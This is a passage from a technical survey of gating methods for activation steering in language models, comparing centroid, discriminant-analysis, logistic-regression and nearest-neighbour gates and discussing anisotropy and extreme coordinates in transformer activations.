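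In use, the method intervenes only on sentences with high uncertainty, early in the solution. It discards the sentence, steers and lets the model write it again. The strength of the push is

η(h) = α · tanh(max(0, (a − wᵀh)/s))

where a and s are the mean and standard deviation of wᵀh for correct activations. The push is zero if the activation scores above the correct class's average, and grows as the score falls below it. About half of all correct activations score below their own average, so many of them still receive a push. With the mean difference in place of w, correct activations received 39% of the strength that wrong ones did. Wang and colleagues report much less overlap between the classes along the Fisher direction.

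On Qwen3-1.7B, DynaSteer raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 69.2% to 74.8%. Replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference reduced this to 72.6% and lowered accuracy on the four other mathematics and coding benchmarks by 1.4 to 5 percentage points. The largest drop amounts to two questions, on a test where each question is worth 2.5 points.

The replacement changed both the gate and the push, so a better gate could have outweighed a worse push. That would explain the apparent conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the mean difference steers better. Testing a Fisher gate with a mean-difference push would show whether this explanation is right.

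### When the classes have different covariances

LDA assumes that both classes spread in the same way. If class c has its own covariance Σ_c, the logarithm of the density ratio becomes

ln[p1(h)/p0(h)] = ½ [ (h − μ0)ᵀΣ0⁻¹(h − μ0) − (h − μ1)ᵀΣ1⁻¹(h − μ1) + ln(|Σ0|/|Σ1|) ]

When the two classes have different covariances, the terms quadratic in h no longer cancel. They leave ½hᵀ(Σ0⁻¹ − Σ1⁻¹)h, which makes the boundary curved, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). Comparing the two Mahalanobis distances is also no longer enough, because the QDA rule includes a term that depends on the determinants of the covariances. Mahalanobis distances to a widely spread class are small almost everywhere, so a gate without this term assigns too many activations to that class.

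A flat boundary fails badly when one class is tight and the other diffuse. Keep μ0 = (0, 0), μ1 = (2, 2) and Σ0 = diag(9, 1), but let the class where the condition is present have a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. Writing the activation as (x, y), the QDA gate fires when

y > 0.22x² − x + 1.45

This region is the inside of a parabola. At (6, 2), QDA gives odds of 18 to 1 that the condition is absent, because the point is four standard deviations from the tight class's centroid. An LDA gate that averages the two covariances gives odds of 55 to 1 that the condition is present, because its odds keep rising with the first coordinate, however far the activation has moved past μ1.

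In high dimensions, a difference in spread can separate the classes even when their averages are identical. Suppose both classes are centred on the same point in 4,096 independent dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 per dimension in one class and 1.1 in the other. Activations then lie about 64 from the centre in the first class and 70.4 in the second, and the standard deviation of these distances is less than 1 in each class. A curved boundary almost never misclassifies an activation, while the best flat boundary misclassifies 49% of them. The advantage would be smaller for real activations, which do not vary independently in every dimension. QDA also requires a separate covariance estimate for each class.

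Fereidouni and colleagues avoid full covariance matrices by applying QDA to one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, they store the mean and variance in the wanted and unwanted classes. Once an ordinary gate selects a token for intervention, their method steers only the coordinates whose current value is more likely under the unwanted class. This accounts for differences in variance but not for how coordinates vary together.

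### Why a distance to one centroid is weaker

QDA reduces to a single-centroid gate when the other class is so diffuse that its density is roughly the same everywhere. The density ratio then depends only on the Mahalanobis distance to the known class. Assuming a flat density is reasonable when the other class could be almost anything, but it wastes information when the developer knows where that class lies.

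Ignoring covariance can greatly reduce a gate's accuracy in high dimensions. Suppose d = 4,096, every coordinate has a variance of 1 in both classes, and the centroids are 10 apart. A gate that compares the distances to two known centroids has an error rate of Φ(−5), which is less than one in a million.

Now suppose the gate uses only μ0 and fires when an activation is unusually far from it. When the condition is absent, the squared distance to μ0 is the sum of 4,096 squared standard normal variables, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. When the condition is present, the mean rises by ‖δ‖² = 100, to 4,196, and the standard deviation is about 93. A threshold of about 4,246 gives a false-firing rate of 5%, but the gate then fires on only about 30% of the activations where the condition is present.

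The classes are as far apart as before, but the squared distance adds up noise from all 4,096 dimensions, while comparing two centroids involves only the noise along δ. To catch 95% of true cases at the same false-firing rate, the centroids must be 17.6 apart for the single-centroid gate and 3.3 apart for the two-centroid gate. The Mahalanobis distance does not help because the variances in this example are equal.

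Measuring distance along one well-chosen direction avoids the problem. DynaSteer's gate measures only from the correct class's average, but along a direction computed from both classes, so noise in other directions has no effect unless it is correlated.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the QDA rule with a range gate on individual coordinates. The range gate steers a coordinate whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted class's mean. If the two classes have equal variances and means one standard deviation apart, the range gate steers 93% of values from the wanted class, while the QDA rule steers 31%.

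The QDA rule suppressed the unwanted behaviour more in all eight combinations of two models, two token-level gates and two tasks, under the same limit on lost capability. On Gemma-3 4B, with the graded token-level gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 3.52% of outputs were toxic when the method steered every coordinate, 3.80% with the range gate, and 1.26% with the QDA rule.

### In-Distribution Steering

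Vogels and colleagues use the distance to one centroid to limit how strongly they steer. They sort prompts by whether the model shows the target behaviour without steering and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.

1. They pool both classes and apply principal component analysis, keeping enough components to explain 40% of the variance.
2. In this smaller space they compute the target class's centroid, its covariance and the 95th-percentile distance threshold described earlier, ε.
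3. They select the layers where the mean difference v classifies the training prompts with an F1 score above 0.7.
4. At each token they add α·v, solving a quadratic equation to find the largest α that keeps the steered activation within ε of the target centroid.

The rule caps steering strength, but it still moves activations that are already in the target class. In the two-dimensional example, with the target centroid at (2, 2) and no dimensionality reduction, ε is 2.45. An activation at (0, 0) and one already at the centroid both move to about (4.3, 4.3), well past the centroid.

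Reducing the number of dimensions addresses the weakness of single-centroid distances. If 50 dimensions contained all of δ in the earlier calculation, the radius test would catch more than 99.9% of true cases instead of 30%. But keeping only the top principal components can discard the class difference. In the two-dimensional example, the first component explains 84% of the variance, so a 40% cutoff keeps only that direction, which has a 35% error. Vogels and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction preserves separation only if the variance between classes dominates the variance within them. This condition fits poorly with their reason for choosing the Mahalanobis distance, that activations should vary little along the concept's direction.

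In-Distribution Steering was tested on seven datasets with six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each method was scored by the share of wrong or unwanted answers it corrected, with a negative score if it spoiled more answers than it corrected. The main comparison was with MERA, which pushes an activation along the mean difference until its dot product with that direction reaches a fixed target. On tasks with one-token answers, In-Distribution Steering scored higher on average than MERA on five of the six models.

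The difference was larger on free text. In-Distribution Steering's average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 across the models, compared with −0.06 to 0.49 for MERA and 0.26 to 0.41 for steering at a constant strength of 1. MERA's output sometimes collapsed into repeated fragments. Text from constant steering at strength 1 was slightly more fluent than In-Distribution Steering's and, on most models, much more fluent than MERA's.

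These results are better evidence for adapting the strength to each activation than for using the Mahalanobis distance. MERA used a single target calibrated on a spam-detection dataset, while In-Distribution Steering computed a new threshold for each behaviour. The ablations varied the share of variance kept, the distance threshold and the cutoff for selecting layers, but none replaced the Mahalanobis distance with a Euclidean one.

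### When a principal axis is the right direction

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, describe conditions under which the mean difference needs no correction for covariance. They make two assumptions:

- The activations of both classes together form a single elliptical cloud, in which all points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean have the same density.
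- A flat plane separates the classes perfectly, and the plane is perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes.

The proof uses symmetry. Reflecting an activation across the separating axis changes neither its density nor its side of the plane, so every deviation from the axis has an equally likely opposite in the same class, and the two cancel in the class average. Both centroids therefore lie on the axis, and δ points along it. The axis is perpendicular to the plane, so moving along δ is the shortest way to cross from one class to the other.

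This is compatible with LDA. If δ lies along a principal axis of the pooled data, it also lies along a principal axis of the average within-class covariance Σ, so Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ and correcting for covariance does not change the direction. The result does not support gates that use the first principal component in general, because the separating axis may be any principal axis, including one with very little variance.

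The two assumptions are strong. Two distinct clusters do not form a single elliptical cloud, so the argument applies to one continuous population cut in two, whereas LDA assumes two overlapping populations. With perfect separation, a better gate also has no errors to remove. If δ lay along a principal axis in the models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, adjusting for covariance could not have raised the AUROC on held-out examples from 0.60–0.89 to 0.96–0.98, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false for those concepts.

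Bodin and colleagues tested whether a model's own fine-tuning data gives better steering vectors by comparing mean differences built from different datasets, but they did not test the geometric claim directly. On Tülu-3-8B, vectors from three of its fine-tuning datasets changed 92% to 99% of the responses they were meant to change, compared with 73% to 98% for four other datasets. But the same three datasets also did better on average on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of them, so the advantage may come from the quality of the data.

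## The case for trained classifiers and stored examples

Discriminant analysis uses covariance as well as class averages, but it still describes each class as a single cluster around one centre. If a class consists of several separate groups, its centre can lie where none of its examples do. A gate can avoid this problem by learning the boundary directly from labelled activations, or by storing the individual examples and comparing each new activation with them.

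### When a class has several clusters

Suppose activations have one dimension, and the stored examples lie at −5, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 5 when the condition is present and at −1, 0 and 1 when it is absent. Both centroids are at 0, so δ is zero and the nearest-centroid gate cannot separate the classes. LDA fails too, because Σ⁻¹δ is also zero. A single-centroid gate that fires close to μ1 does even worse, because the only examples near μ1 are those where the condition is absent.

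A vote among the closest stored examples determines whether a nearest-neighbour gate fires. With three votes, the gate fires for an activation at 3.6, whose neighbours are at 3, 4 and 5, but not for one at 0.4, whose neighbours are at −1, 0 and 1.

Replacing the points with Gaussian clusters of standard deviation 1 makes it possible to compare error rates. Half of the activations with the condition centre on −4 and half on 4, while those without it centre on 0. The two classes are equally common.

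| Gate | Error |
|---|---|
| Nearest centroid or LDA | 50% |
| Best single threshold | 27% |
| QDA | 4.7% |
| Best possible rule (fire beyond ±2.17) | 3.2% |

With enough stored examples and a suitable number of votes, the nearest-neighbour gate approaches the best possible rule. A linear gate can do no better here than the best single threshold, which catches only one of the two clusters. QDA does well because the classes differ in spread. If their clusters alternated along the line so that both classes had the same mean and variance, QDA would do no better than chance.

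Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so some plane can separate almost any handful of cluster centres, whatever their labels. This makes clusters less of a problem for linear gates, but a gate built from class averages may not use such a plane. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts lie close to 10 along some direction, 10% lie close to 2, and harmless prompts lie close to 0. The harmful centroid is at 9.2, so the nearest-centroid threshold is 4.6 and the gate misses the whole smaller cluster, although a threshold of 1 would catch both harmful clusters.

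### Logistic regression and discriminant analysis

Logistic regression can find the better threshold. It has the same flat boundary as LDA, but models only the probability that the condition is present:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

Training chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most likely. Each example affects the boundary in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong label, so examples far from the boundary on the correct side have little effect. In LDA they count as much as any other example, which is why the large cluster at 10 shifts the threshold away from the small cluster at 2.

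When the Gaussian assumptions hold, LDA makes better use of the data than logistic regression. Efron (1975) compared the two by their excess error, the amount by which a fitted classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, summarise his result as showing that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA. Because the excess error of both shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, logistic regression needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to do equally well.

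Efron's result assumes two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and a number of examples that grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed, so it is weak evidence about a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Wang extended the comparison to the support vector machine, which separates the classes with a plane that has a wide gap on either side. The support vector machine was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as LDA when the lowest possible error was 4% to 10%. A variant with a smoother loss function was more efficient than logistic regression, so the efficiency lost by not using the Gaussian model depends on how the classifier is trained.

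Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared logistic regression with naive Bayes. For continuous data, their version of naive Bayes is LDA with every covariance between coordinates set to zero. They proved that with unlimited examples, the error of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the dimension d to come close to its own best error, while naive Bayes can do so with a number proportional to log d.

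Naive Bayes needs so few because it estimates each coordinate separately. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. With m examples per class, the chance that a given average is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²m). There are 2d averages, so all of them are within ε with probability at least 1 − q when

m ≥ ln(4d/q) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this requires 566 examples per class for 1,024 dimensions and 635 for 4,096, so quadrupling the dimensions raises the requirement by only 12%.

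The result needs further assumptions because accurate averages do not guarantee accurate decisions. Neither class can be too rare, no coordinate can have a variance close to zero, and a fixed share of coordinates must differ between the classes. The coordinates also cannot be so strongly correlated that many small errors add up in the same direction. For logistic regression, Ng and Jordan assumed training that directly minimises the number of mistakes, which developers do not do in practice. They expected naive Bayes to be more accurate with few examples and logistic regression to match or beat it with many, and their experiments on 15 datasets supported this.

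The result supports using class averages when examples are scarce, because this form of naive Bayes is a nearest-centroid gate applied after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. It does not extend to full LDA, which must also estimate millions of covariances.

In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for the loss that developers minimise in practice, and tested it on the internal features of pretrained image models. Naive Bayes approached its best accuracy faster in every setting. They reported the switch in the lead for models pretrained on labelled images, and took this to suggest that models trained without labels represent data differently. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so the switch may not occur in them.

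### Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the graded gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, applies logistic regression to steering. It uses three sets of texts:

- The source set shows the behaviour to remove, such as toxic language.
- The target set shows the behaviour to produce instead.
- The control set contains texts that steering should leave alone.

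The source and target sets determine how activations are steered, while the gate learns to distinguish source examples from control examples. The target set can also serve as the control set if it is broad, such as any non-toxic text. If the target is narrow, such as a fixed refusal, a separate control set keeps the model from refusing unrelated requests.

As noted earlier, DSAS fits a logistic classifier to the average activation of each text and applies it to single tokens. Before fitting, it runs principal component analysis on the source and control averages together and keeps five components. It then converts the fitted classifier into one weight vector and one constant in the original d dimensions. The classifier's probability g(h) sets the mix of the original activation and the steered one, T(h):

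h ← (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

If T adds a fixed vector, this is the gated update h + g(h)·α·v. T can also steer in another way, such as by a learned rescaling of each coordinate. A developer can switch steering off at layers where the classifier is inaccurate in cross-validation.

For toxicity, each set had 32 texts. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs for each method at the strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping side effects within two limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge benchmark could fall by at most 3%. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that computes the steering vector from the activation.

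| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Mean difference, constant strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference, DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the gate because both use the same steering vector. Adding the gate reduced the remaining toxicity by 23% to 37%. DSAS's lead over CAST depends partly on the steering method. When DSAS controlled a different method, which pushes activations across a classifier's boundary, toxicity was 11.8% and 13.8% on the two Qwen models, slightly higher than with CAST.

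Fereidouni and colleagues used the same mean-difference vector with CAST and DSAS, and each gate reduced toxicity more than the other on one of their two models. They also tried to stop the models mentioning seven everyday concepts, such as football, and the results were again split. On Gemma-3 4B, 64.7% of the original mentions remained with CAST and 68.0% with DSAS. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures were 66.8% and 66.4%. The tests steered only one layer, which may have put DSAS at a disadvantage because it normally gates many.

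These figures describe the steered output. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured the gate's decisions separately, on 600 new comments from the dataset that supplied the training texts. The classifiers labelled 76% to 80% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Their probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, which matters when the probability sets the steering strength. On single tokens within toxic comments from another dataset, the classifiers picked out the words that people had marked as toxic with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. The researchers did not run a nearest-centroid gate on the same activations, so the results do not show how much the trained classifier improves on class averages.

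### Training the gate while steering

Gates other than classifiers can also be trained. Gurgurov and colleagues adjust theirs so that the steered model predicts examples of the wanted text well. A penalty keeps the steering strength near the best constant value, because the gates can otherwise shrink towards zero. Their score combines how well an answer shows the wanted attribute with how relevant it is. For single attributes, the trained gates scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than constant steering across nine models.

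This kind of training helps most when several steering vectors act at once. Each vector changes the activations that the other gates use, so a gate fitted on unsteered activations receives inputs unlike its training data. For combinations of a language and a behaviour, constant steering scored 49.6 on average, compared with 64.8 for gates trained separately and 82.5 for gates trained together. Centroids computed on the unmodified model would have the same problem. A developer could recompute them with the other vectors active, but Gurgurov and colleagues did not test centroid gates.

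### Voting among stored examples

K-CAST replaces CAST's condition vector with a vote among stored activations, because averaging examples into one vector can discard information about the condition. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models often call an invalid syllogism valid because its conclusion is believable, or reject a valid one because its conclusion is absurd.

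Their steering vector is the average activation on correctly judged arguments minus the average on wrongly judged ones. A negative strength generally made the models more accurate on valid arguments, and a positive strength made them more accurate on invalid ones. The gate therefore decides which way to push:

1. Store the activation of every training argument, labelled +1 if the argument is valid and −1 if it is invalid.
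2. For a new argument, find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Take the majority label ŷ and update h ← h − ŷ·α·v.

The method always steers, so a wrong vote pushes the model in the wrong direction instead of leaving it unsteered. A version of CAST, adapted for comparison, also chose the sign, by checking whether the activation was more similar to a condition vector for valid arguments or to one for invalid arguments.

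They tested both methods on the only two of the eight models that no constant steering strength had improved when the prompt contained no example problems. The content effect in the table is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments, so lower is better.

| Model | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
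| Llama 3.2 3B | No steering | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No steering | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAST | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3 | 5.2 |

On Llama, K-CAST was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than CAST. On Qwen, CAST was slightly better on both measures, although a difference of 0.6 points on 2,400 test arguments could be due to chance.

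Valentino and colleagues do not report how often either gate chose the right sign. Final accuracy is a poor substitute because it also depends on how strongly the model responds to steering. K-CAST's result on Qwen could come from wrong votes or from steering that changed few answers. The task also makes the gate unusually powerful, because the gate has to decide whether the argument is valid, which is the same question the model has to answer. Steering may therefore simply pass the gate's answer to the model.

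The data may also favour stored examples. The arguments follow 27 syllogism patterns, and each pattern could form its own cluster. Voting among stored examples can distinguish clusters that averaging would blur together. The training and test arguments come from the same generator, so these results don't cover new kinds of input. Other researchers have since stress-tested K-CAST on such inputs.

### Several centroids per class

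A gate can also keep a few centroids for each class, which preserves some of each class's structure without storing every example. In the one-dimensional example, a gate with centroids at −4, 0 and 4 fires below −2 and above 2. Its error is 3.4%, close to the lowest possible error of 3.2%.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several centroids to choose a steering direction, but it does not decide whether to steer. It works on selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. It splits the activations for the wanted behaviour into two to six clusters and those for the unwanted behaviour into the same number, then pairs the clusters so that the directions from unwanted to wanted are as similar as possible. In the nearest-cluster version, each new activation receives the direction belonging to the closest centroid in Euclidean distance.

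The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, nearest-cluster steering raised this score by 28.5% over the unsteered model, compared with 16.2% for a single mean difference applied to attention heads. Choosing the direction most closely aligned with the activation worked better than choosing the nearest cluster, raising the score by 34.2%.

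They attribute the gain to separate groups within the truthful activations, such as confident answers and refusals. A two-dimensional plot of one head in Llama 2 7B shows several peaks. The gain is weaker evidence than the plot, because the clustering method they used divides any set of points into as many groups as requested, even if there are no gaps between them.

### Overfitting and the cost of storage

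One objection to trained gates is that they may separate their training examples just by fitting noise, the same problem that weakened Braun's test of LDA. For example, DSAS fits its toxicity gate to 64 texts, while even the smallest model it was tested on has 1,536 dimensions.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reduce the data to five components partly to prevent overfitting, but they found little overfitting without the reduction. Cross-validated accuracy was similar with five components, more than five, or all dimensions, and lower with only one. The clearest benefit was that fitting ran 40 to 57 times faster. When they added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate's output drifted towards 0.5 for every input, which amounts to constant steering at half strength.

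Centroids can also fit noise, as the upward bias in d′ showed, but they aren't flexible enough to fit individual examples. Wang and colleagues found that extra flexibility can hurt performance. When they matched each input to its nearest wanted and unwanted clusters instead of using the fixed pairs, the TruthfulQA score fell on all six models, by an average of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the number of clusters separately for each head and class lowered it by another 0.041.

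The objection about added computation does not apply to trained linear gates. DSAS slowed text generation by 2% to 6% compared with constant steering, but a nearest-centroid gate should slow it by about as much, because it also computes one dot product per token and layer.

Stored examples do need more memory and computation than centroids. At d = 4,096, K-CAST's 2,400 training activations would take up 9.8 million numbers per layer, compared with 8,192 for two centroids. Each decision requires 2,400 dot products, or about 20 million operations, which is only about 0.1% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one token. With a million stored examples, however, searching a single layer would take about half as much computation as the model uses per token, and at 16 bits per number the examples would fill about half as much memory as the model's weights.

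## Do transformer activations have the shape the distance measures assume?

The nearest-centroid gate is optimal when activations spread equally in every direction around their class average, and LDA is optimal when both classes are Gaussian and share a covariance. Activations in language models meet neither condition exactly. Some of these departures have no effect on a gate's decision, but others can make the gate useless.

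Researchers often use one word, anisotropy, for any of four properties:

- **Shared offset:** all activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction.
- **Unequal variances:** activations vary much more in some directions than in others.
- **Extreme coordinates:** a few of the d numbers are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.
- **Varying length:** ‖h‖ differs from one input to the next.

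Activations can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if every activation is a fixed vector of length 100 plus noise equally strong in every direction, the offset is large but the variances are equal.

### Early findings and the dispute over their cause

Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that trained word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect how often a word occurs more than what it means. Subtracting the mean and removing those directions made the vectors more useful in language tasks. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Ethayarajh found anisotropy throughout the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. Timkey and van Schijndel first identified extreme coordinates in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

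*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over what causes anisotropy. Some researchers trace it to training, particularly to the different effects of rare and common words. Godey and colleagues (2024) suggested that it may be inherent to self-attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens.

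Extreme coordinates are not inherent to transformers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model without them, which Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser. This example does not settle whether offsets or unequal variances are inherent.

The disagreement comes partly from measurement. Many studies used the average cosine between random pairs of activations, which is close to 1 whenever the offset is large, even if the variances are equal. Different metrics can therefore lead to conflicting conclusions, as Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) note in *Isotropy Cliffs*.

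### A shared offset changes angles but not distances

One way to measure the offset is to divide the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) calls this the mean-norm ratio. It is 1 when all activations point the same way and close to 0 when they point in all directions equally. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), the ratio was 0.950 for the last-token activations representing 169 demographic groups in a language model. If the activations all have the same length, the average cosine between two of them is the square of this ratio, about 0.90.

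As noted earlier, an offset cancels out of Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances but not out of cosines. Suppose the midpoint between the centroids, b, has length 100, and the mean difference δ has length 5 and is perpendicular to b. The centroids are b − δ/2 and b + δ/2, and the cosine between them is

(100² − 2.5²) / (100² + 2.5²) = 0.9988

The angle between them is only 2.9 degrees, although the Euclidean distance is still 5.

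A high cosine between the centroids doesn't make a gate less accurate if the gate picks whichever centroid has the higher cosine with the activation. The two centroids are equally long here, so that is always the nearest centroid. A gate that compares only one cosine with a fixed threshold can make many more errors. If d is 4,096 and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold on cos(h, μ1) gives an error rate of about 44%, compared with 0.6% for the nearest-centroid gate, because random variation in the activation's length and along b changes the cosine more than the class difference does.

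Mean-centring fixes this. After the developer subtracts b from every activation and centroid, the centroids are at −δ/2 and δ/2. The cosine between them is −1, and the error of a threshold on cos(h, μ1) falls to 0.6%. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes the same problem with cluster centres, which all have high cosine similarity to each other when the offset is large, and also recommends mean-centring.

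Centring would not suit every cosine gate. CAST's score ignores the sign of cos(h, c), so centring the centroids at −δ/2 and δ/2 would give them identical scores. Without centring, the offset can separate them. If c lies along δ and the offset has a component of 10 along c, they score about 0.075 and 0.125. If the offset is instead perpendicular to c, both score 0.025.

Centring can also appear to help more than it does. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compared the model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 across all groups but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one type from 0.455 to 0.375. The overall gain came from putting different types on a common scale. A developer should therefore test centring on the distinction the gate has to make.

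### Variances become more unequal where classes separate

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured the number of principal components needed to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in activations. One or two were enough in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually from layer to layer, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds at every depth. That is still far from equal variance in every direction, where explaining even 50% would take half of the thousands of dimensions.

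Coskun and colleagues measured how evenly the variance of activations is spread across directions, layer by layer, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered multiple-choice questions. Their measure, IsoScore, is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when a few directions contain all of it. In every model, IsoScore peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next, for example between layers 16 and 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. The drop appeared with four prompt formats, and with or without worked examples in the prompt.

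At the same point, activations for different answers separated into clusters. In one test, the accuracy of reading the answer directly from a layer's activations was 26–58% before the drop and 68–96% after it. A developer who picks the layer with the clearest separation may therefore also pick one with very unequal variances.

This does not show that a Euclidean gate works badly there, because IsoScore pools the activations for all answers. Moving the centroids apart can make the pooled variances more unequal without changing the spread within each class, which is the only spread that harms the gate. Sadeghi and Becker got better results on held-out examples by using the within-class covariance, which is more direct evidence that unequal within-class spread matters.

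### Extreme coordinates

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families. They used a common definition of a massive activation: a coordinate with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. The table gives the largest value and the median absolute value in the activation that contained it.

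| Model | Largest coordinate | Median coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size.

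An extreme coordinate can dominate Euclidean distance if it varies between inputs. Suppose the centroids are 5 apart in ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, so the nearest-centroid gate has an error of 0.6%. Adding one coordinate in which the centroids also differ by 5, but with a standard deviation of 100, raises the gate's error to 48%, even though the new coordinate contains a real class difference. LDA's error stays at 0.6% because it gives the new coordinate almost no weight.

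Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also solve the problem in this example. *Ablating Archetypes* objects to this step because the choice of axes in the residual stream is arbitrary. The architecture does make the choice arbitrary, but training makes some axes special, such as those with extreme coordinates.

If the extreme coordinate has the same value in every activation, it cancels out of Euclidean distance. This is close to what happens in practice. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the extreme values occur at a single token position and barely change between inputs.

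*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the activation at the first position in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. At every layer, it was identical for all eight prompts. These models read from left to right, so the first activation depends only on the first token, which is normally the same start marker. In Llama, the first activation's length was about 593, roughly 14 times the typical length at later positions.

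A gate that averages over all prompt tokens includes this vector, while one that uses only the last token avoids it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first token adds a vector of length 59 to the average for a 10-token prompt, but only 6 for a 100-token prompt. The difference of 53 is larger than the length of a typical activation, which is about 42. Two prompts with similar content could therefore be far apart just because one is longer. This is one way the prompt-length bias that Lee and colleagues warned of could arise in CAST. Leaving the first token out of the average would remove this source of bias.

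### How feature length misleads Mahalanobis gates on images

Müller and Hein (2025) tested the assumptions behind the Mahalanobis distance in the most detail, in *Mahalanobis++*. They studied image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models. Their detector should reject images that belong to none of a classifier's 1,000 training classes. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features (the activations just before the final layer) to the nearest class centroid, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and rejects the image if the distance is too large.

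They tested the Gaussian assumption in two ways:

- They drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with the real ones. In SwinV2, a classifier on which the detector worked badly, real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.
- They compared the distribution of centred features with a normal distribution along three directions. In SwinV2 and a second classifier, DeiT3, extreme values were much more common than a Gaussian predicts.

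To test the assumption that all classes share one covariance, they measured the fraction by which each class's variance differed from the shared variance in random directions. They then averaged the squares of these fractions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.24 for DeiT3, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 50%. For a vision transformer trained with extra augmentation and regularisation, on which the detector worked well, the average was 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%.

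Images with longer features received larger distances, whether or not they belonged to a training class, so unfamiliar images with short features passed as familiar. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them.

To fix this, they divided every feature vector by its length before computing the centroids, covariance and distances. This lowered the covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 classifiers and five datasets. For SwinV2 it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Only three classifiers got worse, and two belonged to the family trained with extra augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths were already close to what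 a Gaussian predicts.

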